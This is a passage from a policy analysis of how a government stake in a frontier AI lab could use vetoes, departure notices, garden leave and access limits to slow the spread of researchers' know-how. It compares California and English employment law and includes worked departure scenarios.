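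- **Claims veto:** the lab cannot give up a trade secret claim without consent.
- **Licence veto:** the lab needs consent to license its technology to a company that has hired, or has agreed to hire, more than ten of its researchers within a year.

#### Departure notices

A notice requirement doesn't stop anyone from leaving, but it gives the government time to use its other powers. According to Fortune (2025), the administration was able to keep U.S. Steel's Granite City works open because the company had announced the closure about two months ahead. By contrast, a researcher in California can start at a competitor the day after resigning.

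How often ordinary turnover triggers a notice depends on the number of resignations required. If 10% of the 300 researchers leave each year, independently of each other, an average of 7.5 leave each quarter. Turnover would then reach a trigger of ten in about a fifth of quarters, and a trigger of fifteen in about 1%. Senior staff need a separate list because one of them may know more than fifteen junior colleagues. The lab may not know where departing staff are going, since they don't have to tell it.

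#### Garden leave

In England the lab could write a six-month wait into researchers' contracts, and it would usually have to pay them while they wait. The lab's promise to the government would probably not count as a legitimate interest, so a judge would still have to find the wait reasonable on other grounds.

In California the lab could offer to keep departing staff on the payroll for six months, but ordinary employees could refuse and start work elsewhere, so the duty would amount to an offer of money.

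#### Access limits

Access limits are lawful in both places, and the lab can impose them without changing researchers' contracts. But the security officer would need to understand the research well enough to tell which secrets matter. An officer with a say over who gets access might also exclude researchers because of their nationality, which in the United States could expose the lab to discrimination claims.

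#### The claims veto

This veto would prevent a lab from selling its right to sue, as Inflection did when Microsoft hired its staff. It would also have given a government a say in Waymo's settlement with Uber. But the lab could still choose not to sue without breaking any promise.

The veto could also hurt researchers who took nothing from the lab. They might want a written release before joining a start-up, and the lab could no longer give one on its own. The agreement could allow releases for anyone whose devices an independent examiner has checked.

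#### The licence veto

A competitor could get around the licence veto by signing the licence before hiring the lab's staff. The lab could limit later hiring in the licence, but California courts might not enforce the limit. In *VL Systems v. Unisys* (2007), a state appeal court refused to enforce a clause that stopped a client from hiring a consulting firm's employees, partly because it covered employees who had never worked for that client. The government could instead withhold its consent to the licence until the competitor discloses its hiring plans.

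#### Vetoes and duties

The claims veto and the licence veto fit easily into a company's charter, because a court can treat a licence or a waiver granted without consent as void. But a court can't undo the breach if the lab forgets to send a notice or lets too many people see a secret. The duties to send notices and protect secrets belong in a separate agreement with fines, like the one that T-Mobile broke. *Tools of Statecraft* cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, who considers the government's options for enforcing the U.S. Steel terms fairly weak.

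Researchers might also challenge terms that affect them. The American government generally may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The *Harvard Law Review* comment found no such problem for U.S. Steel as a company, but it left open whether officers or employees could sue if a term violated their own rights. A term that limited what researchers may say after they leave would be more open to challenge than one about licences.

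### Three departures from one lab

Suppose the lab accepts all five terms. Its researchers earn £25,000 a month, and the value of their know-how to a competitor halves every six months. They have no non-competes, so in England they can start a new job when their garden leave ends.

| Event | Share of researchers | Earliest start, California | Earliest start, England | Pay during garden leave, England |
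|---|---|---|---|---|
| One senior scientist joins a foreign competitor | 0.3% | Next day | Six months | £150,000 |
| 25 people leave to found a company | 8% | Next day | Six months | £3.75 million |
| A competitor takes a licence and hires 70 people | 23% | Next day | Six months | £10.5 million |

#### One scientist joins a foreign competitor

The ordinary veto has no effect when a researcher leaves for a competitor, because the lab signs nothing. The vetoes over claims and licences matter only if the competitor asks for a release or a licence. Otherwise, the government has to rely on the notice period, garden leave and access limits.

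The government receives the notice within two days in both places, but in California the scientist may already have started her new job by then. The government could check whether she copied files or plans to share export-controlled technology. If neither is true, it would have no grounds to delay her.

In England, a researcher who kept to her contract would wait six months before joining a competitor, and by then her know-how would have lost half its value. If she instead flew abroad and started at once, an injunction against the competitor might work better than one against her, provided the competitor had a London office.

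Access limits help in both California and England if the departing researcher worked on one part of a model. A chief scientist has to know how the parts fit together and takes that knowledge with her, so a competitor gets everything she remembers in California and at least half of it in England. To do more, the government would need a law that binds her directly, such as a duty to get permission before working for certain foreign labs, or an exit approval rule like China's.

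#### Twenty-five people found a company

Here too, the ordinary veto has no effect unless the founders want to take over some of the lab's assets. The notice would probably arrive when the first senior person resigned. In California the other twenty-four could leave the same day. In England the lab would have six months to persuade some of them to come back, and the founders could not start their business together until their garden leave ended. They could make some preparations, but recruiting colleagues while still employed could breach their duty of loyalty.

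Access limits would do less against a group. In the earlier example of a recipe in ten parts, with five people knowing each part, 25 people picked at random would know three or four parts on average. But founders choose their colleagues, and could collect the whole recipe with ten people, one for each part.

The claims veto could be more useful. Investors in the new company might want the lab to promise not to sue, especially if the founders had recruited colleagues before resigning. The lab could make that promise only with the government's consent, and in return the government could set conditions on the new company, such as security standards or a veto over a later foreign sale. This would work in either place, but only if the investors thought a lawsuit was a serious risk.

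The licence veto would matter only if the founders also wanted to use the lab's code or patents.

#### A competitor takes a licence and hires seventy people

The usual veto over the disposal of key assets might not cover a non-exclusive licence, because the lab still owns everything it had before and its lawyers could argue that it has disposed of nothing. A veto over licences removes that doubt, and a veto over giving up legal claims covers any waiver that comes with the licence.

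In California, refusing the licence would not stop the competitor from hiring all seventy people the next day. The government could make better use of its veto by allowing the licence on conditions, for example that the competitor hires only forty people or meets certain security standards. The competitor would agree only if it preferred the licence with those conditions to having no licence.

The government would have more influence in England, because the competitor would want seventy people immediately and the lab could not release them early without the government's consent. The government could give that consent on the same terms as the licence. It could also review the licence under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets it look into a deal up to five years afterwards, according to the University of Warwick's *National Security and Investment Act*. The CMA could consider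 whether the team amounted to an enterprise.

This influence depends on the lab's ability to keep paying. Garden leave for seventy people would cost the lab £10.5 million over six months, and it would have lost almost a quarter of its researchers. If it ran out of money and stopped paying them, they could treat their contracts as broken and leave. Even if it kept paying, the competitor could hire all seventy after six months without the licence.

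### Whether the terms would drive people away

Researchers may prefer a lab that does not report their resignations to a government or make them wait before they can change jobs. Terms that require either could cause some of the departures they were meant to delay.

In this example, six months of garden leave halves the know-how that each departing researcher takes to competitors, so it would increase the total reaching them only if departures more than doubled, from 30 a year to over 60. This calculation leaves out the damage to the lab, which would lose a fifth of its researchers every year at 60 departures. A government that also wants a strong lab should accept a much smaller rise in departures than one that cares only about slowing the spread of know-how.

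The objection is stronger in California, where garden leave is voluntary and so does little to slow the spread of know-how. Access limits do more, but they also make daily work slower and more isolated. If they drove out even a few senior people who knew the whole recipe, the lab could lose more than the limits protected.

Even terms that bind only the company can affect what its staff earn. A buyer may pay less for a lab whose deals need a government's consent. If the special share cut the value of the lab's stock by 10%, a researcher with a $4 million stock grant would lose $400,000.

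In England, some researchers might leave while the government and the lab were still negotiating, before anyone asked them to accept longer notice periods. Applying the terms only to new recruits would avoid this, but at a departure rate of 10% a year, about 59% of today's researchers would still be on the old terms after five years.

A government could offset some of these effects by requiring the lab to pay leavers their full salaries during garden leave and let their stock continue to vest. With 30 leavers a year, the salaries would cost £4.5 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. The government could also copy the U.S. Steel ban on pay cuts.

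A government should avoid giving itself a veto over pay rises or new contracts. Thomas Lenz, a lawyer who represents employers, worried in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* that U.S. Steel's managers might lack the authority to make binding agreements with staff if the government could veto them. The problem would be worse for an AI lab, which may have only a few days to match a competitor's offer.

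If only one lab had these terms, it would also be at a disadvantage in competing for staff. The government could remove that disadvantage by obtaining the same share in every American lab, but each company would have to agree. In *AI*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes government stakes, warns that government directors on the boards of competing companies could end up managing the whole industry, and shared staff terms would be an obvious first step.

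Congress could instead pass a law that applied the same notice and access rules to every frontier lab, without the government owning shares in any of them. It could also require paid waiting periods, if it expressly overrode California's ban on non-competes. If it exempted small labs because of the cost of complying, researchers who disliked the rules could move to an exempt start-up. Labs abroad would not have to follow the law and could offer American researchers jobs with no restrictions on leaving.
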